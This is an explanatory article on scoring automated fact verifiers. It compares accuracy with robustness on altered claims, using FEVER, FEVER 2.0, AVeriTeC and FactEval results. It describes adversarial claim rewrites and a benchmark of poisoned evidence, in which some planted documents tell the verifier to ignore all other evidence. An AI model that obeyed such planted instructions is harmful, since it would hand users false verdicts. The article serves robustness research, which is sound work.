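# Accuracy and robustness as separate scores for automated fact verifiers

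## Fact verifiers, raw claims and transformed claims

A fact verifier is a model that takes a claim and some evidence and returns a label stating whether the evidence supports the claim. Researchers score verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of claims with known correct labels. They can also alter those claims, for instance by rewording them or adding a "not", work out the correct label for each altered claim, and score the same verifier again. Accuracy is the score on the original claims, and robustness is the score on the altered ones.

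### The task and its labels

Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, give the example claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that names Peter Yates as the film's director and D'Antoni as its producer, so the correct label is REFUTED.

The verifier is the stage of a full fact-checking system that predicts a verdict. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, describe the usual order: the system picks out claims worth checking, searches for evidence, predicts a verdict and sometimes writes a justification. Its users might include professional fact-checkers, content moderators and citizen journalists, whom Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, name as the intended beneficiaries of automated checking.

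Verifiers also check text that language models produce. A model that summarises a report may add a statement that the report doesn't support, and a verifier can catch this by comparing each statement with the report. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers also use verifiers as reward models, using their verdicts to train another model to be more factual. A systematic error in the verifier would then affect the model being trained. Work on checking model output often uses the term "groundedness evaluation", which Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) treat as interchangeable with fact verification in *AdvERSEM*.

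Benchmarks differ in the number of labels. FEVER, a large Wikipedia benchmark from 2018, has three: SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO, the last for claims that can't be settled from Wikipedia. REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO can be hard to tell apart. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. They advised annotators to choose NOTENOUGHINFO because a person can hold two citizenships. One could dispute the label of the Bullitt claim in the same way, since a film can have two directors. REFUTED is correct only if the Wikipedia sentence names the sole director, as most readers would assume.

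Two-label schemes drop the NOTENOUGHINFO label in different ways. Dhole and colleagues discard claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Seo and colleagues instead label each statement as attributable or not attributable to a document, so statements the document contradicts share a label with statements it doesn't address. This difference matters when someone alters a claim. If every claim is either supported or refuted, negating a claim reverses its label. Under the attributable scheme, the label may stay the same. For example, a document that doesn't mention Shakira's citizenship supports neither "Shakira is Canadian" nor "Shakira is not Canadian", so both statements are labeled not attributable.

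### Altering a claim

The raw set consists of a benchmark's claims and labels as published. Testers make a transformed set by altering raw claims in a specified way and giving each altered claim the label that is correct after the change. The evidence usually stays the same. Thorne and Vlachos did not change it because new evidence would have needed new annotation.

They altered the Bullitt claim in two ways. The first was to reword it as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". This is as false as the original, so the correct label remains REFUTED and the change is label-preserving. The second was to add a "not", giving "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The same Wikipedia sentence now supports the claim, so the correct label becomes SUPPORTED and the change is label-flipping. A verifier that relied only on the words shared by the claim and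 the evidence would tend to give all three versions the same label, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

A transformation type is a kind of alteration that testers apply to many claims. Swapping characters preserves the label if the claim remains legible. Replacing a name can preserve the label or flip it, depending on whether the new name is an alias or belongs to somebody else. Hedging is harder to label. Dhole and colleagues treat adding "People don't doubt that" before a claim as label-preserving and adding "The general public doubts that" as label-flipping. The second choice is open to dispute, since a claim can be true while the public doubts it. Testers decide the label of a transformed claim, and they can be wrong, just as annotators can.

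Altering claims can also change the mix of labels. Thorne and Vlachos applied their negation rules only to SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, so only 15% of their new claims had the label NOTENOUGHINFO. They had to discard claims at random from the larger classes to restore the balance.

A raw set is the starting point of a given test, and its claims need not be natural or untouched. The annotators of FEVER wrote many of its claims by mutating other claims, and its successor, FEVER 2.0, consists of claims that contestants wrote to make verifiers fail. Dhole and colleagues nevertheless use FEVER 2.0 as a raw set and alter its claims to obtain the transformed set.

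### The two scores and the two averages

Dhole and colleagues define accuracy as performance on the raw dataset and robustness as accuracy on the transformed sets. For a fact verifier, these are the shares of raw and transformed claims that it labels correctly. This definition of robustness differs from measures reported in other work, such as the size of the drop between the two scores or the share of verdicts that stay correct when claims are altered.

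A transformed set normally contains several transformation types, and a study may use several benchmarks, so researchers have to combine the scores. A macro average is the mean of the group scores, so each transformation type or benchmark counts equally, whatever its size. A micro average is the score over all claims pooled, so each claim counts equally.

Macro F1 is the mean of a verifier's F1 scores across all labels. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims given the label that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. Seo and colleagues report macro F1 because it keeps a verifier from scoring well merely by favouring the more common label.

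### FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC

Testing verifiers on altered claims grew out of the FEVER dataset. Thorne and colleagues gave annotators sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write short factual claims. The annotators then mutated these claims in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, replacing an entity or relation with a similar one, replacing it with a dissimilar one, making the claim more general, and making it more specific. Other annotators, who did not see the original sentence, labelled the claims and recorded the sentences that justified each verdict. The dataset contains 185,445 claims.

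In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without simply adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this. Such regularities weaken a benchmark because a model can learn the annotators' habits instead of the task.

FEVER also came with a stricter measure than label accuracy. Under the FEVER score, a verdict of SUPPORTED or REFUTED counts only if the system has also retrieved a complete set of evidence sentences. The first baseline system scored 50.91% on labels alone and 31.87% with the evidence requirement. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition held the same year, in which entrants built systems that retrieved evidence from Wikipedia and predicted one of the three labels.

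Thorne and Vlachos then used regularities in the dataset to write adversarial claims for the entrants. They found the most common word pairs in the training claims, such as "is a" and "directed by", and wrote 65 rules that rephrased or negated claims containing them. The rules generated 29,495 new claims from 2,708 existing ones. Label accuracy fell by 11 to 29 percentage points across the systems they tested.

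This work served as the baseline for a second competition, FEVER 2.0, which took its format from earlier "build it, break it, fix it" contests. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the three phases. Builders submitted verification systems. Breakers each submitted up to 1,000 new claims designed to make those systems fail, with equal numbers per label. Fixers could use half of these claims to repair a system, while the organisers held back the other half as a blind test. Eight systems took part, including the baseline and four from the first competition, but only one team submitted a fix.

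The organisers rated attacks by potency and systems by resilience. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, had introduced both scores, also in 2019. An attack's potency is the average amount by which the systems fall short of a perfect score on its claims, multiplied by the share of those claims that are correct, meaning that they are grammatical, carry the right label and meet the rules of the task. A system's resilience is its average score over all the attacks, with more weight on attacks that have a higher share of correct claims.

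Multiplying by correctness reversed the ranking of two methods in the experiments that introduced the scores. Before the correction, an automatic paraphrasing method caused more errors than handwritten rules did, with a potency of 65.64% against 63.16%. But only 34% of a sample of the paraphrased claims were correct, against 89.5% for the rules, and the corrected potencies were 22.32% and 56.53%. Unmodified claims from the test set reached 43.46%. Most of the paraphraser's apparent success was therefore weak evidence about the verifiers, since a verifier that seems to fail on a mislabelled or garbled claim may not have made an error.

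The results of the building phase of FEVER 2.0 were as follows.

| System | FEVER score (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| UCLMR | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Athene | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

Papelo came first on resilience but seventh of eight on the ordinary test set, an early case of the two rankings differing. Some of its resilience may have come from a tendency to answer NOTENOUGHINFO rather than from interpreting the claims more accurately. In their own earlier test, Thorne and Vlachos had noticed that Papelo mostly gave this answer for altered claims. The label requires no evidence, so defaulting to it earns credit in a balanced set.

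Resilience also differs from robustness as Dhole and colleagues define it, because it is based on the FEVER score, which depends on both retrieving evidence and judging it. Dhole and colleagues supply the evidence with the claim and score only the label. On one group of nine paraphrased claims in the competition, the systems chose the right label 43% of the time on average but had a FEVER score of zero, because no system found the right evidence for a claim it labelled correctly.

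The breakers' claims became a dataset, also called FEVER 2.0. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, lists its size as 1,174 claims. *Claim Verification using a Multi-GAN based Model* (2021) lists 391 supported claims, 396 refuted claims and 387 with not enough information, which add up to the same total. A study that keeps only the supported and refuted claims has fewer than 800.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues built AVeriTeC from 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. They objected that the claims in FEVER and similar datasets are purpose-made, and that the refuted ones come from corrupting true sentences. Annotators broke down the reasoning behind each verdict into questions and answers, with sources on the open web. They searched only for documents that predated the claim, a safeguard that Schlichtkrull and colleagues call approximate. A fourth label covers conflicting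 evidence and cherry-picked claims, which are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

Journalists tend to investigate claims that look false, so 62.0% of the claims in AVeriTeC's test set are labelled refuted and only 25.5% supported. If a study drops the other two labels and otherwise keeps these proportions, a verifier that always answers "refuted" will score about 71%. Raw accuracy on AVeriTeC should be compared with that baseline. On FEVER 2.0, which is nearly balanced, the same verifier would score about 50%.

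### Other meanings of robustness

Some researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to bad evidence. Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks on claims from attacks on evidence, in which somebody plants or edits documents that the system will retrieve. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks on evidence. It holds the claim and its correct label fixed and varies the proportion of poisoned documents in the evidence. Some poisoned documents are genuine articles with a date or quantity changed, and others contain an instruction to ignore all other evidence.

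A verifier should follow the evidence exactly when testers alter a claim, but when they poison the evidence, it must also weigh the reliability of its sources, because following a forged document exactly will give the wrong answer. A good score on one of these tests is therefore weak grounds for expecting a good score on the other.

"Robust" can also mean that a verifier performs steadily across benchmarks. Seo and colleagues, who offer their findings as a guide to building "more robust fact verifiers", pooled examples from 14 benchmarks in fields including medicine, law and news. MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for verification, fell well behind the best large model on two of these benchmarks, both of which require complex reasoning. Such differences between sets of published claims help show the range of material a verifier can handle, but they don't show how MiniCheck would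 respond if someone inserted "not" into a claim it had labelled correctly.

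## What the two scores can and cannot show

Accuracy and robustness are each an average over a set of claims. A verifier that scores 85% for accuracy and 75% for robustness did worse on the altered claims, but the two scores don't show how many of its correct verdicts became wrong. Counting those requires comparing its verdicts on each claim before and after the alteration.

### Four outcomes for each pair of claims

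Suppose each raw claim has exactly one altered version. The verifier can be right on both versions, only the raw one, only the altered one, or neither. In the table below, *b*, *l*, *g* and *n* are the shares of pairs with these outcomes, respectively, so they add up to 1.

| | Altered claim right | Altered claim wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw claim right | *b* (both right) | *l* (lost) | *a* |
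| Raw claim wrong | *g* (gained) | *n* (neither right) | 1 − *a* |
| Total | *r* | 1 − *r* | 1 |

Raw accuracy is *a* = *b* + *l*, and robustness is *r* = *b* + *g*.

Raw accuracy alone puts no limit on robustness. A verifier with *a* = 0.85 could lose every correct verdict and gain none, which gives *r* = 0, or it could keep them all and correct the other 15%, which gives *r* = 1. Two verifiers with the same raw accuracy can differ almost as much just because one of them ignores negation. Suppose the only labels are supported and refuted, and each altered claim is the negation of the raw one. A verifier that ignores "not" gives both versions the same label, so it is right on exactly one of them, and *r* = 1 − *a* = 0.15. A verifier that always gives the negated claim the opposite label is right on both or wrong on both, so *r* = *a* = 0.85. If few of the raw claims contain a negation, these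 two verifiers will be hard to tell apart on the raw set.

Knowing both scores narrows things down but still doesn't fix *b*. The share right on both versions can't exceed either score. It also has a lower limit. The verifier is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the raw claims and a share 1 − *r* of the altered ones, and even if these errors never fall on the same pair, they affect at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*) of the pairs. The rest must be right on both versions, so

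max(0, *a* + *r* − 1) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*a*, *r*).

For *a* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.75, the two extremes are as follows.

| Outcome | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Only raw claim right | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Only altered claim right | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neither right | 0.15 | 0 |

Of the claims that the verifier judged correctly in raw form, it therefore gets between 12% and 29% wrong once they are altered. The figure would be 25% if its errors on the two versions were independent. For typos it is probably nearer 12%, because a claim that was hard before the typo is usually still hard after it. Negation can raise the figure toward 29%, since a verifier that ignores "not" gets the negated claim right exactly when it got the raw claim wrong.

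If the two scores add up to more than 1, the distance between the limits equals the verifier's error rate on the set where it scored higher, which is 0.15 here. The limits are closer together for very accurate verifiers. With scores of 0.97 and 0.87, the loss is between 10% and 13%.

A study from outside fact verification counted all four outcomes. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) tested two code models that write assertions, formal statements engineers use to check chip designs. One alteration replaced the identifiers in the design code with neutral names, which doesn't change what the code does. Each model had to produce 295 assertions before and after the renaming.

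| Outcome | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 128 | 185 |
| Lost | 31 | 21 |
| Gained | 60 | 18 |
| Neither right | 76 | 71 |
| Accuracy before renaming | 53.9% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy after renaming | 63.7% | 68.8% |
| Share of right answers lost | 19.5% | 10.2% |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose by almost ten points, even though nearly a fifth of its originally correct answers became wrong. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any loss from 0 to 67% of those answers. Qwen's accuracy barely moved, although 39 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Aditi checked 30 of the lost answers by hand, across both models and three kinds of alteration, and found none that were correct but had been marked wrong by the scoring program.

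These figures follow the rule that the change in accuracy equals gains minus losses. *TIVS* (2026) derives this rule for models that answer questions about images, and notes that accuracy stays the same when the two are equal. If there are only two labels and a change to the input preserves the correct label, the share of verdicts that change equals gains plus losses. This second rule fails with three labels, because a verifier can move from one wrong label to another.

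For such counts, the raw accuracy in the table has to cover only the claims that have an altered version. When Aditi reordered the terms of logical conditions, only 280 of the 295 cases contained anything to reorder, and DeepSeek's raw accuracy was 53.2% on those cases, compared with 53.9% on all 295. The model's answers also have to be repeatable. If a verifier samples its answers at random, some verdicts will change even when nobody edits the claim, and a tester would need to run the raw claims twice to count them. Aditi avoided this by having the models always choose the most probable next word.

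### How the mix of changes affects robustness

Robustness also depends on what testers put into the transformed set. Let *w* be the share of transformed claims with a label-preserving change, *k* the verifier's score on those claims, and *f* its score on the claims with a label-flipping change. Then

*r* = *wk* + (1 − *w*)*f*.

A verifier with *k* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.45 has a robustness of 0.77 if 80% of the changes in the set preserve the label, and 0.65 if half of them do. The mix can also reverse a ranking. A second verifier that scores 0.70 on both kinds of change has a robustness of 0.70 under any mix, so it ranks below the first verifier on the 80% set and above it on the even one. The two tie when 62.5% of the changes preserve the label.

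The language model GPT-4o showed such a gap on the test set that Dhole and colleagues checked by hand. It scored between 0.80 and 0.95 on each of five types of change that preserve the label, such as adding a topic or a source to the claim. On four types that flip the label, including adding "not" and inserting "hardly", it scored between 0.50 and 0.67. When the claims in each group are pooled, its scores are 0.89 for label-preserving changes and 0.58 for label-flipping ones. Its robustness would therefore be 0.83 on a set where 80% of the changes preserve the label, and 0.74 on a set split evenly between the two groups.

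Testers don't always choose the mix deliberately. Only three of the 20 raw claims behind that test set contained a negation, so removing a negation produced three altered claims and adding one produced 17. For their larger, automatically generated sets, Dhole and colleagues kept an altered claim only if GPT-4o classified it and the original as entailing each other or, for label-flipping changes, as contradicting each other. The proportions in such a set depend partly on which changes a claim allows and partly on which ones pass the filter, and neither has much to do with how often people make these changes.

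Separate scores for the two kinds of change are also useful because they catch opposite faults. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity errors, where the model's answer changes although the correct label doesn't, from invariance errors, where the correct label changes but the model's answer stays the same.

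A verifier that ignores "not" will never make a sensitivity error over that word. If testers shorten "did not" to "didn't", or add two negations that cancel out, the remaining words are the same, so it returns the same verdict. It therefore keeps its correct verdicts on all label-preserving tests of negation, and only a change that flips the label can expose the fault. The opposite extreme is a verifier that reverses its verdict after any edit. If it judged the original claim correctly, it will also be right about the negated claim, but wrong about every version with a typo or paraphrase. A real verifier receives one version of a claim at a time, so it couldn't behave exactly like this, but one that treated odd wording as a sign of falsehood would come close on supported claims.

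Suppose there are two labels and two verifiers, each with a raw accuracy of 0.85 on every part of the set. One verifier ignores "not" and is otherwise unaffected by edits, while the other changes its label after every edit. If 80% of the edits preserve the correct label, the first has a robustness of 0.71 and the second has 0.29. If half of them do, both score 0.50, and a single robustness score can't distinguish the two verifiers, although they need opposite repairs.

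Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the rigid kind of failure with images of handwritten digits. They took a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change within a set limit per pixel. They then altered images within that limit to make people read a different digit. People changed their reading of 37% of the images altered by an automatic method and 88% of those altered by hand. The model agreed with people on 60% and 12% of these images respectively, which is roughly the share that people still read as the original digit, so its score depended almost entirely on that share.

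This evidence is about images and is only an analogy for text, where no limit on pixels applies and three letters can reverse a claim. Tramèr and colleagues also prove, for any kind of input, that finding a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the labelling task itself. Testers who alter claims therefore have to work out the new label and can't infer it from the size of the edit. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that training a model against one kind of error makes the other kind worse, but this is a separate claim that needs evidence from training experiments.

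### Alternative measures

Researchers have called several other measures "robustness", and most of them can be written in terms of the four outcomes. Measures that use several rewrites of each claim cannot, and neither can the Stability Error Rate, which *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) introduced for verifiers that receive extra evidence while the claim stays the same.

| Measure | Formula | Blind spot |
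|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *a* − *r* = *l* − *g* | Gains cancel losses |
| Relative drop | (*a* − *r*) / *a* | Gains cancel losses, and a small value can accompany poor scores |
| Attack success rate | *l* / *a* | Omits claims that were wrong in raw form, and may count faulty rewrites as successes |
| Accuracy given that the raw claim was right | *b* / *a* | Covers a different subset of claims for each verifier |
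| Worst case over several rewrites | Share of claims, among those right in raw form, with at least one wrong verdict after rewriting | Grows with the number of rewrites, and one faulty rewrite is enough |
| Stability Error Rate | Share of claims for which extra evidence changes a SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict | Takes no account of which verdicts are correct |

The relative drop equals the attack success rate minus *g*/*a*, so it can never exceed that rate. For Qwen in the renaming test, the relative drop is 1.5% and the attack success rate is 10.2%. For DeepSeek, the relative drop is −18%, which suggests that the alteration helped, while the attack success rate is 19.5%. Readers need to know which formula a study used, because the names are not reliable. For example, the figures that *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) reports as attack success rates match the relative drop.

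A high attack success rate can also result from faulty rewrites. The correctness factor in FEVER 2.0's potency score was meant to address this problem. *AtomEval* (2026) breaks each claim into its component facts and counts an attack only if the rewrite preserves them. In its experiments on FEVER, the conventional rate overstated the number of valid successes.

A verifier's accuracy on reworded claims, counting only those it judged correctly in their original wording, is 1 minus the attack success rate. This score measures how often a correct verdict survives rewording, but it is hard to compare between models because each is tested on a different set of claims. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models answer them wrongly. On one question set, a single paraphrase caused errors on 9.91% of the 5,437 questions that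 GPT-5 had answered correctly and on 40.12% of the 2,106 that the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. GPT-5's questions presumably included many harder ones, so the comparison may understate its advantage. Testing only the questions that both models got right would be fairer, but it would leave out most of the questions GPT-5 answered correctly.

The denominator also matters when paraphrases are rejected. Yu and colleagues count an error only if another model accepts the paraphrase as equivalent to the original, but they keep questions with rejected paraphrases in the total. A poor paraphraser therefore makes the tested model look more robust. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, paraphrases from an untrained generator caused errors on 34% of the questions LLaMA-3.1-8B had answered correctly, and those from the trained generator on 55%. But only 65% of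 the untrained generator's paraphrases passed the equivalence check, against 87% of the trained one's. If the pass rates were similar for the questions LLaMA had answered correctly, the error rates among valid paraphrases were about 53% and 63%. Roughly half of the apparent difference would then come from the difference in pass rates.

When each claim has several rewrites, a worst-case error rate counts the claims where the model fails on at least one of them. This measure is relevant if an adversary can try different wordings until one works. GPT-5's error rate rose from 9.91% with one paraphrase to 26.04% with the worst of five. If its failures were independent across paraphrases, the worst-case rate would be about 41%, so they seem to be concentrated on certain questions. A worst-case rate means little without the number of rewrites, because adding more can raise it but never lower it.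 It also doesn't distinguish between a claim the model gets wrong once in five attempts and one it gets wrong every time.

Yu and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on up to eight paraphrases of each question in a set called PopQA. It answered 14.30% of the individual paraphrases correctly. It got every paraphrase right for 3.79% of the questions and at least one right for 24.32%. After they fine-tuned the model on difficult paraphrases, these figures became 16.95%, 8.06% and 23.03%. Depending on which figure is used, one could describe the effect of the fine-tuning as a modest improvement, a doubling or a slight decline.

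The Stability Error Rate measures how often a verifier changes its decision when it is given more sentences after it already has enough evidence to support or refute a claim. It dates from when verifiers were usually trained on FEVER and relied on whatever sentences a search component retrieved. Krishna and colleagues reasoned that the extra sentences should not alter the decision. The better version of their own system, which derives its verdict from a chain of word substitutions between claim and evidence, changed its decision in 5.73% of cases, compared with 9.36% to 12.35% for three competing systems. Lower is better, but a verifier that answered "refuted" to every claim would have a perfect rate of zero, and correcting a mistake after reading more evidence would raise the rate. The measure is therefore informative only alongside label accuracy, which Krishna and colleagues also report.

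Measures of change have a related weakness when raw accuracy is low. The verifier that answers "refuted" to every claim keeps its 71% accuracy on two-label AVeriTeC after any label-preserving change, so its drop and its attack success rate are both zero. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. When Mamta and Cocarascu replaced some letters with look-alike characters, Gemma had a smaller relative drop than Mistral (8.0% against 9.1%), but it judged only 56% of the altered claims correctly, compared with 76% for Mistral. Mistral is therefore the better choice for such claims.

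A weak verifier can show a small relative drop partly because its accuracy was already close to guessing, which yields 0.50 on a balanced two-label set. A verifier that falls from 0.55 to 0.51 has a relative drop of only 7%, but it has lost 80% of its advantage over guessing. One that falls from 0.90 to 0.80 has a larger relative drop, 11%, but has lost only 25% of its advantage. Accuracy on the altered claims avoids this problem because the second verifier scores far higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.51.

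### One combined score or several

A single number is convenient for ranking verifiers or deciding which version to release, and *b*, the share of pairs on which the verifier is right both times, is a good candidate. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses a general form of it. A contrast set is a group of similar inputs around an original one, often with different correct labels, and a model passes only if it is right on every input in the group. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of a pair of questions about which plant genus, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species and which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" can get one right but not both.

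The score *b* is hard to raise with a shortcut. On pairs that consist of a claim and its negation, a verifier that ignores "not" or always gives the same answer has *b* = 0, whatever its raw accuracy. An average of accuracy and robustness would give either verifier 0.50 on such pairs. For measuring whether a verifier's answers reflect what a claim asserts, *b* is the best single figure available.

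The share of pairs in which a verifier is right on both claims, *b*, has two drawbacks as a single score. First, it doesn't show which claims the verifier gets wrong. A value of 0.60 could come from a verifier that is right on every raw claim and 60% of the altered ones, from one with the reverse record, or from one with scores of 0.85 and 0.75 whose errors never fall in the same pair. Second, *b* depends heavily on accuracy. If a verifier is right on 80% of all the claims in a collection of pairs, *b* must lie between 0.60 and 0.80, and at 95% it must lie between 0.90 and 0.95. A verifier can therefore have the higher *b* because it is more accurate overall, even if its errors are spread across more pairs than they need to be. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* addresses this by calculating which values are possible at a given accuracy and how they are distributed, so that a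 model's result can be judged against that range. This method also requires the accuracy figure, so it doesn't support publishing *b* alone.

The other way to combine the scores is a weighted average. If a share *x* of the claims that a verifier will meet in use are altered in the tested ways, its expected accuracy is (1 − *x*)*a* + *xr*. This is the right number to maximise for someone who knows *x*, but *x* differs between users. A verifier with *a* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.60 is better than one with *a* = 0.82 and *r* = 0.80 only if fewer than about 29% of claims are altered. A newspaper checking politicians' statements and a platform facing people who reword false claims to evade detection could therefore reasonably choose different verifiers. Each can calculate its own average if *a* and *r* are reported separately, but not if it is given only an average that someone else has weighted. Where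 an adversary picks the alteration, no average is adequate, and the verifier's lowest score on any transformation type matters most.

There is therefore a strong case for keeping accuracy and robustness apart, but the same reasoning shows that a third score is needed. The shares of the four outcomes add up to 1, so three numbers determine them all, and *a*, *r* and *b* are enough. Aditi recommends a similar set for benchmarks of code models: accuracy on the original inputs, the share of right answers that stay right after alteration, and the share of all answers that change between right and wrong. Anyone who has run a verifier on both versions of each claim already has the verdicts needed to calculate the third figure. If every raw claim has both a label-preserving and a label-flipping version, five numbers are enough: raw accuracy, plus robustness and the share right on both versions for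 each kind of change.

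## Experiments that change only the wording

Verifiers have become much less accurate in experiments that add typing errors and odd spellings to claims. Some lose more accuracy than others, so the verifier that is most accurate on published claims can be less accurate than others on noisy ones. Accuracy usually falls only slightly when a language model rewords the claims fluently.

### FactEval

The benchmark FactEval, by Mamta and Cocarascu, applies 16 kinds of change to FEVER's test claims, or 17 if contractions and expansions count separately. The test set has 9,999 claims divided equally among three labels, so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. The evidence supplied with each claim stays the same.

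Some changes are slight, such as shortening "did not" to "didn't" or writing "23" as "twenty-three". Others imitate typing errors by swapping, repeating, inserting or deleting characters, as in "novl" for "novel". Phonetic respelling takes variants from a dictionary of spellings people have used, such as "wasss" for "was". Look-alike replacement turns "Annie" into "Aññie", and LEET, an online style that uses numbers and symbols for letters, gives "5candal is a M3xican band". Respelling, look-alikes and LEET each have a light version that alters 25% of the words or characters and a heavy one that alters 50%. The program picks the words to alter at random, so it often misses the ones the verdict depends on.

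Mamta and Cocarascu tested BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on FEVER's training claims, and three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They prompted these three without training them on FEVER, giving them instructions either alone ("zero-shot") or with six worked examples ("few-shot").

Gemma's results are hard to use because two of the published tables conflict. In one, Gemma scores 77.4% zero-shot and 61.3% few-shot on the raw claims. The other splits the claims into negative, neutral and positive groups, and Gemma scores at most 64.4% zero-shot in any group, so its overall zero-shot score can't be 77.4%. One of the tables probably has its zero-shot and few-shot columns swapped.

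The other models' accuracy on a selection of the changes was as follows.

| Change | BERT (%) | Mistral few-shot (%) | Mistral zero-shot (%) | Llama few-shot (%) | Llama zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 83.8 | 72.7 | 66.6 | 57.4 |
| Contractions | 81.4 | 81.9 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| "and true is true" added three times | 80.3 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 41.2 | 44.7 |
| Jumbled word order | 73.2 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
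| Typos | 75.0 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 44.2 |
| Phonetic respelling, 50% | 64.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 39.6 |
| Look-alikes, 25% | 75.6 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 55.6 | 49.8 |
| Look-alikes, 50% | 70.9 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| LEET, 25% | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| LEET, 50% | 48.7 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 38.2 | 37.5 |

On unaltered claims, BERT is ten points more accurate than few-shot Mistral. It is three points less accurate than Mistral when the claims contain typos, and 14 points less accurate under the heavier phonetic respelling. Typos raise BERT's error rate from 6% to 25%, but Mistral's only from 16% to 22%.

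Mistral's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of noise. The two models are about level on the lighter look-alikes and the lighter LEET, and BERT leads on the heavier versions of both, although under heavy LEET each model gets more claims wrong than right. Counting the lighter and heavier versions separately, Mistral scores higher on 13 of the 20 altered sets and BERT on seven, in several cases by a fraction of a point. BERT averages 73.7% over all 20 and Mistral 74.5%, so BERT's ten-point lead on raw claims disappears on this mixture of noise.

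Changes to a prompt that raise accuracy on raw claims can lower it on altered ones. Adding worked examples raises Mistral's accuracy by 11 points on raw claims and by about as much on claims with typos, but lowers it on both LEET sets. For Llama, the examples raise accuracy by nine points on raw claims but lower it by more than three when the phrase "and true is true" follows the claim. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the extra words disrupt the pattern Llama has picked up from the examples. When they asked Mistral to reason step by step without examples, its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.1% on raw claims but fell from 46.6% to 42.7% under heavy LEET.

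These scores treat all errors alike. In Mamta and Cocarascu's printed examples, look-alike characters often changed the verdict from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information". If a person reviews the undecided claims, this failure is milder than calling a false claim true. A few apparent failures may not be errors, since one character swap turned 1997 into 1979, changing the claim's meaning.

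Most of the attack success rates in FactEval are in effect relative drops in accuracy, so verdicts that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. When zero-shot Llama receives claims with contractions, its accuracy falls from 57.43% to 47.55%, a relative drop of 17.2%, which is also the reported success rate. If the original and altered sets contain the same claims, Llama could have lost anything from 17% to 91% of its correct verdicts. For BERT, which is much more accurate, the range is 13% to 20%.

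### How much of BERT's loss is due to noise

BERT loses 12 to 13 points even when the edit is a contraction, an expansion or a number written as a word. Many FEVER claims, such as "LinkedIn is based in Russia", contain nothing to contract or expand and no number, so these edits should leave them unchanged. BERT's scores for six of the mildest edits also lie within 0.7 points of each other, which is more likely to have a common cause than to mean that all six are equally harmful.

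The drop in BERT's score may be a side effect of the software, because some altered claims in FactEval's published examples have also lost their capital letters or gained a space before the full stop. It may also be that the altered sets contain only the claims that could be edited, and that these are harder for BERT to verify. Mamta and Cocarascu don't explain the drop, and few-shot Mistral loses only about two points on the same edits.

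This weakens the comparison under typos. BERT and Mistral already score about the same on the claims with contractions, at 81.4% and 81.9%. From there, typos lower BERT's score by a further 6.3 points and Mistral's by 3.7, a much smaller difference than the raw scores suggest. The result for phonetic respelling is weakened less. The heavier version lowers BERT's score by a further 17 points and Mistral's by fewer than four.

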